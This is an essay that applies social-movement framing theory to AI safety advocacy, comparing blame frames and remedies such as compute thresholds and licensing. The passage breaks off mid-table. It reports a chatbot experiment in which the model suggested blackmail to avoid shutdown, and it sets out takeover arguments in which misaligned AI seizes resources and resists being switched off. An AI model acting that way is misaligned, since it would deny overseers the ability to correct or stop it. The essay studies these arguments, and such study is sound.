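# How AI Risk Was Framed: Frame Alignment and Frame Bridging in AI Safety Advocacy

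## Framing theory and the groups that warn about AI

Framing is how campaigners define a problem, name who or what is to blame and propose a remedy. Sociologists who study social movements have used the word in this sense since the 1980s. It fits AI safety advocacy well, in which researchers, donors, policy organisations and protesters have tried since about 2014 to persuade others that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. At different times, these advocates have likened the danger to pandemics and nuclear war, warned of bioterrorism, appealed to national security and competition with China, and allied themselves with people worried about children, consumers and jobs. Governments, companies and publics took up some of these descriptions more readily than others. It is an open question how much this was due to the framing, rather than to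 money, access to powerful people and the continued improvement of AI systems.

### From Goffman to Snow and Benford

The sociologist Erving Goffman set out the idea of framing in *Frame Analysis* (1974). He called frames "schemata of interpretation", which people use to notice an event, recognise what kind of event it is and name it. A passer-by who sees a woman lying in the road may take her for a casualty and call an ambulance, or take her for a protester and look for a placard. A frame is a way of interpreting events that picks out what matters, what caused it and what it calls for.

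Goffman wrote about experience in general. Students of social movements at the time had little use for his idea, because the resource mobilisation school, which explained movements by their money and organisation, treated beliefs as largely irrelevant. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), David Snow, Burke Rochford, Steven Worden and Robert Benford tried to connect framing with the study of social movements. They drew on fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements, and asked how such groups win people over. Their answer was frame alignment, which means linking a movement's interpretation with that of the people it wants to win, so that their interests, values and beliefs fit the group's goals and activities. They held that some form of alignment is necessary for even slight participation in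 a movement, and that organisers have to keep renewing it.

In 1988, Snow and Benford examined what activists put into a frame. They wanted to go beyond descriptions that treated a movement's beliefs as an automatic result of bad conditions. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) later explained that activists produce meanings in competition with officials, opponents and the media. The product is a collective action frame, a set of beliefs and meanings that advocates build to win supporters and justify their campaigns. The 1988 paper identified three core tasks for such frames and began an account of resonance, the degree to which an audience finds a frame credible and important.

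The three tasks resemble the three parts into which John Wilson divided ideology in a 1973 textbook. In her reading list for the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Soc 924*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver invites students to consider whether later scholars improved Wilson's ideas or just repackaged them. In *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, Snow and Benford acknowledged their debt to Wilson but said they had added an account of how activists construct and contest the three parts.

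### The core framing tasks

*Diagnostic framing* means saying what the problem is and who or what is to blame. People who agree on the problem often disagree about the blame. In the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, Benford found peace groups quarrelling over the main cause of the nuclear threat. Some blamed moral decline or runaway technology, others blamed the defence industry, capitalism or an outdated system of states, and still others blamed the United States, the Soviet Union or both. People can also be angry at someone other than the party they blame. Bert Klandermans and colleagues surveyed Dutch farmers who held the European Union responsible for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government.

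*Prognostic framing* means saying what should be done and by what strategy. Herbert Haines described how the American movement against the death penalty divided on this point into abolitionists, who wanted to end capital punishment, and litigators, who worked to save individual clients. A diagnosis tends to limit which remedies sound reasonable. For example, activists who blame capitalism for the arms race will have trouble supporting a treaty on missile numbers with much enthusiasm.

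*Motivational framing* means giving people reasons to act. It is a separate task because someone can accept both the diagnosis and the remedy and still do nothing. Benford and Snow describe it as moving people "from the balcony to the barricades". Some disarmament activists had talked so much about the scale of the nuclear threat that they doubted they could do anything about it. They kept going by telling one another that they had a duty to try.

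### The four alignment processes

*Frame bridging* links two or more compatible but previously unconnected frames. The other frame may belong to another movement or to a body of opinion that nobody has organised yet. In the late 1980s, West German activists campaigning against the World bank and the International Monetary Fund brought in peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Gerhards and Rucht, in *Mesomobilization Contexts*, used leaflets to reconstruct how the campaigners did this. The campaigners offered a broad story about imperialism and hegemonic power in which groups with quite different concerns could find a place.

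*Frame amplification* clarifies or invigorates a value or belief that the audience already holds. The Chinese students who occupied Tiananmen Square in 1989 expected the government to call them counter-revolutionaries. According to Jiping Zuo and Benford, they therefore kept their demands reformist and chose tactics that fit old Chinese stories of self-sacrifice and devotion to the community, qualities that Beijing's citizens already admired.

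*Frame extension* widens a movement's frame to include concerns that matter to potential supporters but were not originally its own. Scott Davies studied a campaign in Ontario for public funding of religious schools. Its activists took up both multiculturalism, presenting religion as a culture in need of protection, and parents' freedom to choose a school. Movements that extend their frames tend to fall into disputes over ideological purity and turf. Sarah Babb found that in the American labour movement of the 1870s and 1880s, ordinary members stretched the frame in directions their leaders disliked.

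*Frame transformation* replaces an old understanding of an issue with a new one. Aaronette White observed a Black feminist collective that used FBI statistics and social science to refute racist and sexist myths about rape. Drink-driving in the United States is probably the better-known case. Hardly anyone saw it as a major social problem before Mothers Against Drunk Driving arrived in the early 1980s, according to a summary from The Communication Initiative, and the bereaved parents who spoke for the group had credibility that few other campaigners could match.

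### Telling the processes apart

Campaign messages mix these processes, and an analyst can tell them apart only by knowing what the movement and its audience believed beforehand. A message attempts transformation if people must give up their present understanding of the issue to accept it. If they need not, the message is bridging when it joins the movement's frame to a second one, meaning a worked-out view of some other problem that already has its own adherents and that nobody had tied to this issue. It is extension when the movement has adopted a new concern as a cause of its own. It is amplification when neither side has taken on anything new and the message only puts more emphasis on a value the audience already holds.

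An advocate could rewrite this plain statement of AI risk in each of the four ways: "Companies are building AI systems that they may be unable to control, and those systems could kill everyone."

| Process | The situation beforehand | The message rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Officials plan for pandemics, and nobody has connected that planning with AI | "Governments prepare for pandemics because a single outbreak can kill millions. AI that escapes control belongs in the same emergency plans." |
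| Amplification | The audience believes that nobody may risk another person's life without consent | "Nobody asked you whether a company may gamble with your family's lives." |
| Extension | The group has campaigned only about extinction, while parents worry about chatbots | "We want a halt to AI that nobody can control. We also want age limits on chatbots, and we will campaign for both." |
| Transformation | The audience thinks of AI as a tool that does what its user tells it | "AI is no longer a tool that waits for instructions. It acts, and its makers cannot tell you what it will do." |

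Bridging and extension are the hardest pair to separate, since both bring in something from outside. Imagining the original problem solved helps to tell them apart. If engineers proved that advanced AI would always stay under human control, the group that had extended its frame would still have an obligation to parents to campaign for age limits, while the group that had bridged to pandemic planning would no longer need anything from the planners.

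The labels also depend on the audience and the time. A programmer who has watched an AI agent ignore instructions may already think of AI as something that acts, so for them the message in the last row is only amplification. A new link can become commonplace within a few years, after which repeating it is no longer frame bridging.

### Ideologies, slogans and framing effects

An ideology is broader than a frame and lasts longer. Benford and Snow describe it as a fairly coherent and durable set of beliefs that influences everyday life as well as politics. Pamela Oliver and Hank Johnston complained in *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research* (2000) that scholars had begun to use "frame" as another word for ideology. Snow and Benford agreed that the two are different. They see ideologies as cultural material that activists draw on to build frames, and that also limits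 the frames they can build.

Many early advocates of AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and from longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations deserve great weight now. Both are close to being ideologies. The extinction frame, which presents advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival, draws on them, but a listener can accept it without having heard of either. Frames can therefore gain support from people with different ideologies. By April 2026, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who have very little ideology in common, had both endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities that included "Keeping Humans In Charge".

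A slogan condenses a frame or states part of one. "We Shall Overcome" and "Homeless, Not Helpless" remind people of a whole interpretation they already know. "Pause AI" gives a remedy without a diagnosis, so a stranger who reads it on a placard has to guess the reason.

Psychologists use "framing effect" for something narrower than movement framing. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the descriptions gave the number of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred the programme with the certain result, compared with 22 per cent when they gave the number of deaths, although the outcomes were identical. The experiment varied only the wording and measured individuals' choices. Movement framing changes the substance, including who is guilty and what they must do, and activists work it out by arguing with one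 another and with their opponents.

Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, released one that flopped, about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on another detail in the same research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This is not a framing effect in the strict sense, because the two words refer to different facts, but Spartz did not change his account of the problem or its remedy.

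### Who has warned about AI

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about uncontrollable AI to a wide readership in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been making the argument for longer, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025. Much of the funding came from technology fortunes, notably those of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn. Policy groups include the Future of Life Institute, the British organisation ControlAI and Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems can evade human control. PauseAI and Stop AI organise protests, and in 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, one outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

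Company staff are harder to classify, because many advocates work on safety at the firms whose products they fear. Others have left. Jeffrey Ladish quit Anthropic and founded Palisade, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, thinks too many people in the field are "too cozy with AI companies". Moskovitz and Tallinn were themselves early investors in Anthropic.

Many of these people tried to persuade elites long before they tried to persuade the public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously, which produced a supply of trained people for AI companies, think tanks and government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game" and says the broader attempt to build a mass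 movement began around 2023. ControlAI now pays YouTube creators. One sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 combined. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expected a popular campaign to do more harm than good.

Treating this mixture as a social movement is therefore an analyst's choice. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, prefer the term "epistemic community", meaning a network that forms around shared ways of producing knowledge. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, asked whether the community was a movement. In June 2025, a researcher from Social Change Lab, writing for Waging Nonviolence (2025), still described the "AI safety movement"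 as something in the future.

Snow and colleagues based their theory on groups that wanted people to join, but AI safety advocates spent most of their first decade focused on officials and executives who would not join. A minister who funds an AI safety institute does not become a participant by doing so. In such cases, an analyst can trace uptake, meaning the use of a frame by people outside the group that proposed it, anywhere from a mention in a speech to a rule or a budget. Snow and colleagues claimed in 1986 that frame alignment is necessary for participation, and applying that claim to uptake requires new evidence.

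## Who or what is to blame: technical difficulty or corporate racing

Critics of AI companies disagree about what makes the technology dangerous. Some say the problem is that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably share human aims. Others accuse companies of racing one another and cutting corners. In September 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the moral beliefs of people inside those companies. Many researchers in AI ethics blame the concentration of power in a few firms, and regard talk of extinction as a distraction from what those firms are already doing.

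### Technical difficulty

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* draws on the "instrumental convergence thesis" that Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* for the first of its five premises. He held that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. A system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. So a system could be dangerous even if no one gave it a malicious goal.

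Yudkowsky and Soares went further. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the case in MIRI's *The Problem*, roughly as follows:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, so machines that far surpass people in every field will probably follow.
2. Such machines will pursue goals stubbornly, because long and complicated tasks require it.
3. With present methods, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. Developers can train a system until it behaves well, but they cannot check what it is aiming at.
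4. A superintelligent machine with the wrong goals would have reason to seize resources and remove rivals, and it would be able to do so.

In a sentence that Lawfare quotes from their book, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone would die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" built a superintelligence with today's methods. MIRI adds that it makes no difference "whether it's built by a private company or by a military". The argument does not depend on the builder's motives. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* likewise predicts disaster by default even from systems "built and deployed with good intentions".

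MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Much of that confidence rests on the third premise, which they support partly with an analogy. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, yet it produced people who crave sugar and invent junk food. MIRI's leaders expect AI training to miss its target in the same way. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises this style of reasoning as vague and too dependent on parables. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* lays out a similar chain more neutrally. It gives each premise a substantial probability and makes the strength of the conclusion depend on quantities such as how far the machines' goals differ from ours and how easily they could cause destruction. The resulting risk is high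 enough to justify worry but far below 90 per cent.

### Racing companies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The signatories, eventually more than 30,000, described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race", according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). The same sentence went on to say that not even the creators of these systems could understand or reliably control them, so the letter combined the race with the technical problem. The argument about racing can nevertheless stand alone:

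1. Each company fears that a rival will overtake it if it slows down.
2. Safety work takes time and money, so companies under this pressure skimp on it.
3. AI is becoming powerful enough for skimping to end in catastrophe.

In the racing frame, competition is to blame for an accident, whatever fault finally causes it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, treated the AI race and rogue AI as separate sources of catastrophe. They compared the AI race to the nuclear arms race, in which taking part can serve each side's short-term interest and leave everyone worse off. On this account, a catastrophe could happen without anyone behaving especially badly.

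Former insiders have been less forgiving. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, said when he resigned in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted by the commentator Andrew Doyle). Nolan (2026) reported Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 under the headline *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people asking afterwards why companies were racing to build something that their own staff thought might destroy humanity.

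The AI researcher David Krueger gave a Canadian parliamentary committee several reasons why companies are racing to build AI, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said that companies want to make a great deal of money and think someone else will build the technology if they don't, and that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity. Krueger thought the companies' main mistake was believing that nobody could stop the race.

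Some critics blame companies for racing without believing in superintelligence. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, thinks the coming harms are much less frightening than extinction and entirely avoidable. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, he accuses companies of "rushing recklessly ahead" with one narrow kind of product: agents that run for days without supervision and with few limits on what they may do. A company could quickly reverse its choice to pursue these agents.

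### The beliefs of the people building AI

Hendrycks's essay *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), published by AI Frontiers, concerns total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the greatest sum of wellbeing. His argument has four steps:

1. Utilitarians count the wellbeing of all sentient beings impartially, with no preference for humans.
2. AI systems may become sentient, and may be able to produce far more happiness than people from the same resources.
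3. Utilitarians would then have reason to favour the machines, or at least to risk human extinction for the sake of an enormous and happy machine population.
4. Many influential people at AI companies hold utilitarian or similar views.

He concluded that the public should regard these views as a "severe insider threat". He thought them more dangerous than accelerationism (whose adherents want intelligence to spread through the universe whether or not humans survive) because utilitarianism sounds kind and utilitarians can promote it openly.

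The fourth step is the weakest. Hendrycks relied on estimates by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because they believe it will be fitter to survive. He cited no survey. He also listed personal ties between Anthropic's leaders and the founders of effective altruism, including a shared house, a marriage and a former marriage. Such ties are weak evidence of what anyone would do if they had to choose between human survival and machine happiness. Hendrycks acknowledged that perhaps none of the people he named would endorse extinction, and claimed only that some utilitarians might think the risk worth taking.

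As a remedy, he suggested that the US government could block utilitarians' influence inside the companies once machines can do most AI research. Until then, he said, developers should bring their systems closer to common-sense morality, which allows people to care more about those closest to them.

Effective altruists answered him in an online discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One pointed out that their movement worries about human extinction "almost obsessively". Another observed that anyone who wanted blissful machines to inherit the universe would first have to solve the alignment problem, since a misaligned superintelligence would not pursue machine wellbeing either. This second reply makes Hendrycks's case depend partly on the technical one, because builders' goals for a superintelligence matter less if nobody can control what it pursues. The builders' beliefs could still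 affect whether they risk building it.

Hendrycks was not the first to blame ideology. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL" in 2023 for a family of philosophies that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) still attributed the effort to build a "Digital God" to "dangerous ideologies". But many AI safety advocates came from effective altruism, so this diagnosis blames them too. It also gives people with no interest in restraining AI companies an argument against these advocates. Mathur reports that on 16 September 2026 an account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of Donald Trump with the caption that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist country".

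### Concentrated power

AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that have already happened, such as biased decisions, mistreated workers and environmental damage. In their view, these harms come from human prejudice and unequal power, which technology reflects and magnifies, so better engineering alone will not fix them. They think a machine is very unlikely to escape human control in the foreseeable future. They also note that talk of such a machine benefits companies by making their products sound powerful and attracting investors and recruits. They conclude that corporate power is to blame, and that warnings of extinction help to protect it.

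*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes this position and its rival as stereotypes that many people don't fit, but the grievances behind this position are specific. Companies that now invest heavily in alignment previously fired some of their ethics critics. The linguist Emily Bender said the elite are interested in extinction because they would not suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), called extinction a fantasy that "distracts from the real damage AI is already doing". Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called it a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

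Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts were just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. It does much less to answer the complaint about their effects, because a sincere warning can still impress investors. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* notes that well-meaning academics may serve corporate interests unintentionally. Whether the warnings draw attention away from present harms is a separate empirical question.

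The two camps agree about some causes. Both worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and both think technology companies seldom take their responsibilities seriously. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* draws on these shared concerns by asking why, whether or not extinction is likely, "ruthless private companies" should have such power.

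### The same quarrel in the disarmament movement

Benford recorded similar disputes among the peace groups of the 1980s over the cause of the nuclear threat. Benford and Snow report that such disputes occur within organisations as well as between them.

Most of the culprits the peace groups named have a counterpart in the argument about AI. Groups that blamed runaway technology resemble MIRI, and those that blamed a general decline in morality have something in common with Hendrycks. The defence industry and capitalism correspond to the AI companies and the economic system that rewards them. Groups that blamed the superpowers or the system of states resemble people who now blame rivalry between governments for the speed of AI development.

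In Austin, Texas, groups campaigning for a nuclear weapons freeze disagreed over whether to focus on underlying causes, such as the power of the weapons industry, or on the politicians and policies driving the arms race. The textbook chapter *The Role of Ideas* describes this dispute and summarises a study by Daniel Cress and David Snow of fifteen organisations working on behalf of homeless people. The study found that clear diagnoses and remedies were the most important factor in whether these organisations achieved their goals. Blaming "the government" for "homelessness" was too vague, and it was better to complain about conditions in the shelters and demand that shelter managers fix them.

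### Whether a named culprit persuades more people

Pauline Ketelaars's *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?* (2016) tested this on a larger scale, using postal surveys from 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2012. Researchers handed out more than 20,000 questionnaires and got back 6,096. Of those who replied, 5,495 answered all three relevant questions, on why they took part, who or what was to blame, and what should be done.

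Ketelaars and two colleagues broke the organisers' published platforms into 583 separate claims, 186 of which assigned blame. Coders then checked which of these claims each protester repeated, in any wording. After allowing for the issue, the country, the number of culprits in the platform and whether the claim was a headline slogan, Ketelaars estimated how often protesters would repeat each kind of blame:

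| What the organisers blamed | Examples from the platforms | Protesters repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| A specific person, party or organisation | The Tories, the minister of defence | 35% |
| A general group | Banks, world leaders | 22% |
| An abstract cause | Privatisation, people's attitudes | 13% |

Under these rules, "our poor understanding of AI" would be an abstract cause, "AI companies" a general group and "OpenAI" a specific target. Protesters would therefore be least likely to repeat the technical diagnosis. Claims about extinction would be at a further disadvantage, because protesters repeated claims about everyday life more often than remote or technical ones (13 per cent versus 7 per cent).

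Ketelaars illustrated the result with two Dutch student protests against the same education cuts. In Amsterdam, the organisers talked mostly about the national economy and blamed the government and politics in general. In The Hague, eight months later, they said more about students' own lives and also blamed a party and a minister, Halbe Zijlstra. The organisers' claims did better overall in The Hague, at 12.5 per cent against 8.7 in Amsterdam, but their claims about blame did only slightly better, at 24 per cent against 22.

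These figures are limited evidence because Ketelaars surveyed only people who had already turned up, at demonstrations large enough to count as successes. She also surveyed them only once, so she could not tell whether the organisers had persuaded anyone or had named a villain the crowd already disliked. Other things being equal, environmental protesters repeated their organisers' accusations only a little over half as often as anti-austerity protesters did, which Ketelaars thought natural for a problem with so many possible culprits. AI resembles climate change more than tuition fees in that respect. The study also did not include the officials and executives whom AI safety advocates courted first.

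### Solving one problem without the other

If engineers had a fast, free and reliable way to give an AI system exactly the aims they intended, every company would presumably use it, and racing could no longer lead to an accidental takeover. If the method were slow or expensive, some companies would skip it. On their book's website, in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with Volkswagen and Boeing, whose troubles did not come from a deep scientific mystery. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down, and two crashes killed 346 people.

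Even if a method for controlling AI were free, people with bad intentions could still use obedient machines to do harm. Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, fears "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans" much more than he fears a machine revolt. Perfect control would make such abuse easier, and rivals would have strong reasons to race for it.

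If the racing stopped and one careful, well-funded project had no competitors, it would have more time, but on MIRI's account it would still not know what to do. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first real test of a superintelligence would come when it already had the power to overpower humanity. MIRI thinks the work could take several generations of researchers. It doubts that even a generously funded crash programme would succeed, partly because so few people could tell a safe proposal from a lethal one.

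The two diagnoses mostly complement each other. Technical difficulty explains why building a superintelligence would be dangerous, and racing explains why people are trying to build one before they know how to make it safe. Yudkowsky and Soares accept both. They think no team could succeed with anything like present methods, and that even if success were barely possible, a company would "fumble anyway".

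The remaining disagreement is about how hard the technical problem is, and it greatly affects who deserves blame. If a careful company could solve the problem, then the careless ones are at fault and it makes sense to help the careful one win. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued along these lines in a 2026 essay. According to Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, he complained of some companies' "disturbing negligence" over sexualised images of children, an apparent reference to Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, and doubted that they would manage the dangers of autonomous AI any better. If no company could solve the problem with current methods, Anthropic is just another competitor. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Anthropic looks responsible only because observers are "grading on a curve", and that it changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it cannot meet them.

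### The cost of blaming a company

Blaming corporate racing is awkward for the many advocates who work at these companies, take money from their investors or need access to their models. The technical diagnosis suits them best because they can state it without accusing an employer. OpenAI also stated it in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence and said it had no solution for "steering or controlling" such a system. Ten months later, after a wave of resignations, OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike accused the company of denying it the resources it needed. Leike and Coxon both made their accusations as they left.

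Blaming a company can also make its leaders less willing to listen to advocates. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei dismissed some of the people who raised the alarm in 2023 and 2024 as the "least sensible voices". He wrote that they called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them and made a backlash inevitable. He did not say whom he meant, but advocates who hope to influence Anthropic will still see that they could be dismissed in the same way.

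Keeping quiet is also risky, because critics in AI ethics already accuse the safety community of neglecting conflicts of interest, and every advocate who spares a company out of prudence gives them another example. Blaming competition in general is the obvious compromise, since a safety researcher can do so in front of a chief executive, who may well agree. But executives can also cite competition as a reason to carry on, as Krueger described to the Canadian committee, and those who feel trapped in a race will not readily accept that their company is at fault.

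## What should be done: research, licences, limits on computing power, or a halt

AI safety advocates have proposed four main remedies. Governments could fund research into making AI controllable, license the companies that build it, restrict the computing power used to build it, or ban the most dangerous systems. These are competing prognostic frames, and people who favour one often think another is useless or even harmful. American states have mostly passed laws that require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, which none of the four camps had made its first priority.

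### Technical research

Research appeals most to people who blame AI risk on technical problems that they think enough good work could solve. Some researchers look for training methods that reliably give a system the aims its developers intended. Much of the remaining work is measurement. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices act out the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. The testers compare how often each group succeeds.

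Safety staff at AI companies and donors from effective altruism have long favoured this remedy, and governments took it up quickly. Britain put £100 million into an AI taskforce in 2023 and turned it into a testing institute that November, when the United States announced its own. In 2025 the British institute and its partners started a £15 million fund for alignment research. Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which Moskovitz has done much of his giving, says that a 2024 summit in Seoul established a network of such institutes and that 16 companies signed safety commitments there. Some companies have made if-then commitments, promising to add safeguards or stop if a model proves able to do something dangerous.

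Research cannot make anyone act on its results. The institutes have no power to block a release, so a company that fears its rivals can read a worrying test report and release its model anyway. The tests may also be poor, and Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that policymakers expected of them. Safety research can also speed up development of the products it is meant to restrain. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, which later made ChatGPT good enough to sell.

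Supporters of research can fairly answer that the other remedies depend on it. A licensing agency would need reliable tests to assess AI systems, and a government that had halted AI development would need evidence that it was safe to let companies resume.

### Licences

At a US Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an agency to license AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests for specific dangers, such as a model's ability to copy itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who testified beside him, favoured a safety review before release, like that for medicines.

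Licensing makes the most sense if the danger comes from companies cutting corners. It assumes that a careful company could build advanced AI safely and that an examiner could tell which companies are careful. It would also reduce the pressure to race, since a company that spent six months on safety tests would know that its competitors had to do the same.

Critics replied that licences would protect the companies that already had them. A compliance bill of $10 million a year, for example, would hardly affect a company with revenue of $5 billion but could bankrupt a start-up. Established companies also have the staff to advise the agency on its rules. IBM's witness at the hearing opposed a new agency and wanted to regulate particular uses of AI instead. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of two other laboratories of attempting "regulatory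 capture". Meta was giving its models away at the time and had its own reasons to oppose licences.

Altman had told the senators that the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects. That exemption would help a start-up while it was small, but the start-up would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. In 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. This is hard to reconcile with the view that he proposed licences purely to keep rivals out, since OpenAI was by then a much larger incumbent. It also suggests that his first proposal was not a settled conviction.

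### Limits on computing power

The third remedy starts from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can find out what a company's researchers are thinking. A government can impose duties on any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, or cap the amount allowed. It can also control who gets the chips, as the United States does with exports to China. Specialists in AI governance developed these ideas, which suit people who blame racing, because competitors who distrust each other can check a physical quantity more easily than a promise.

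President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and requires its maker to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Neither threshold limited how much computing power a company could use.

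Engineers estimate a language model's training compute with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25, operations. This is well over the European threshold but less than two-fifths of the American one. To reach 10^26 in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming that each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a project of that size is hard to hide.

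The weakness of limits on computing power is that a better method can produce the same capability with fewer operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, thought this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because dangerous models might soon come from clusters too small to monitor.

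Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Kaplan had said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest could still be above the threshold. He roughly estimated that if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. The threshold would therefore still work for now, but another threefold improvement would lower the figure to about 3.3 × 10^25. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then catch more and more harmless models. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, so it uses compute as a first filter and leaves room for judgement.

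In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss as another basis for limits. It measures how badly a model predicts text before later training shapes its behaviour, and it falls as models improve. Companies would agree on limits and cross each one only when they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their systems. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks, chiefly that later training can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his example of three successive versions of Claude Sonnet that had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could push companies towards more of that later training, which has its own risks.

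*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable, without limiting the total. In its example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, while serving customers takes 51 per cent. Dean and Larsen admit that determined cheating would defeat the basic version of their accounting, but they think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6 per cent. Kaplan's disclosure is less of a problem for this proposal, because the limit slows both training and the research that makes training more efficient.

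### A halt

Three documents show how the demand for a halt developed. The Future of Life Institute organised the first two, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the third.

| Document | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model | At least six months | The laboratories themselves, or governments if they refused |
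| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support | Not specified |
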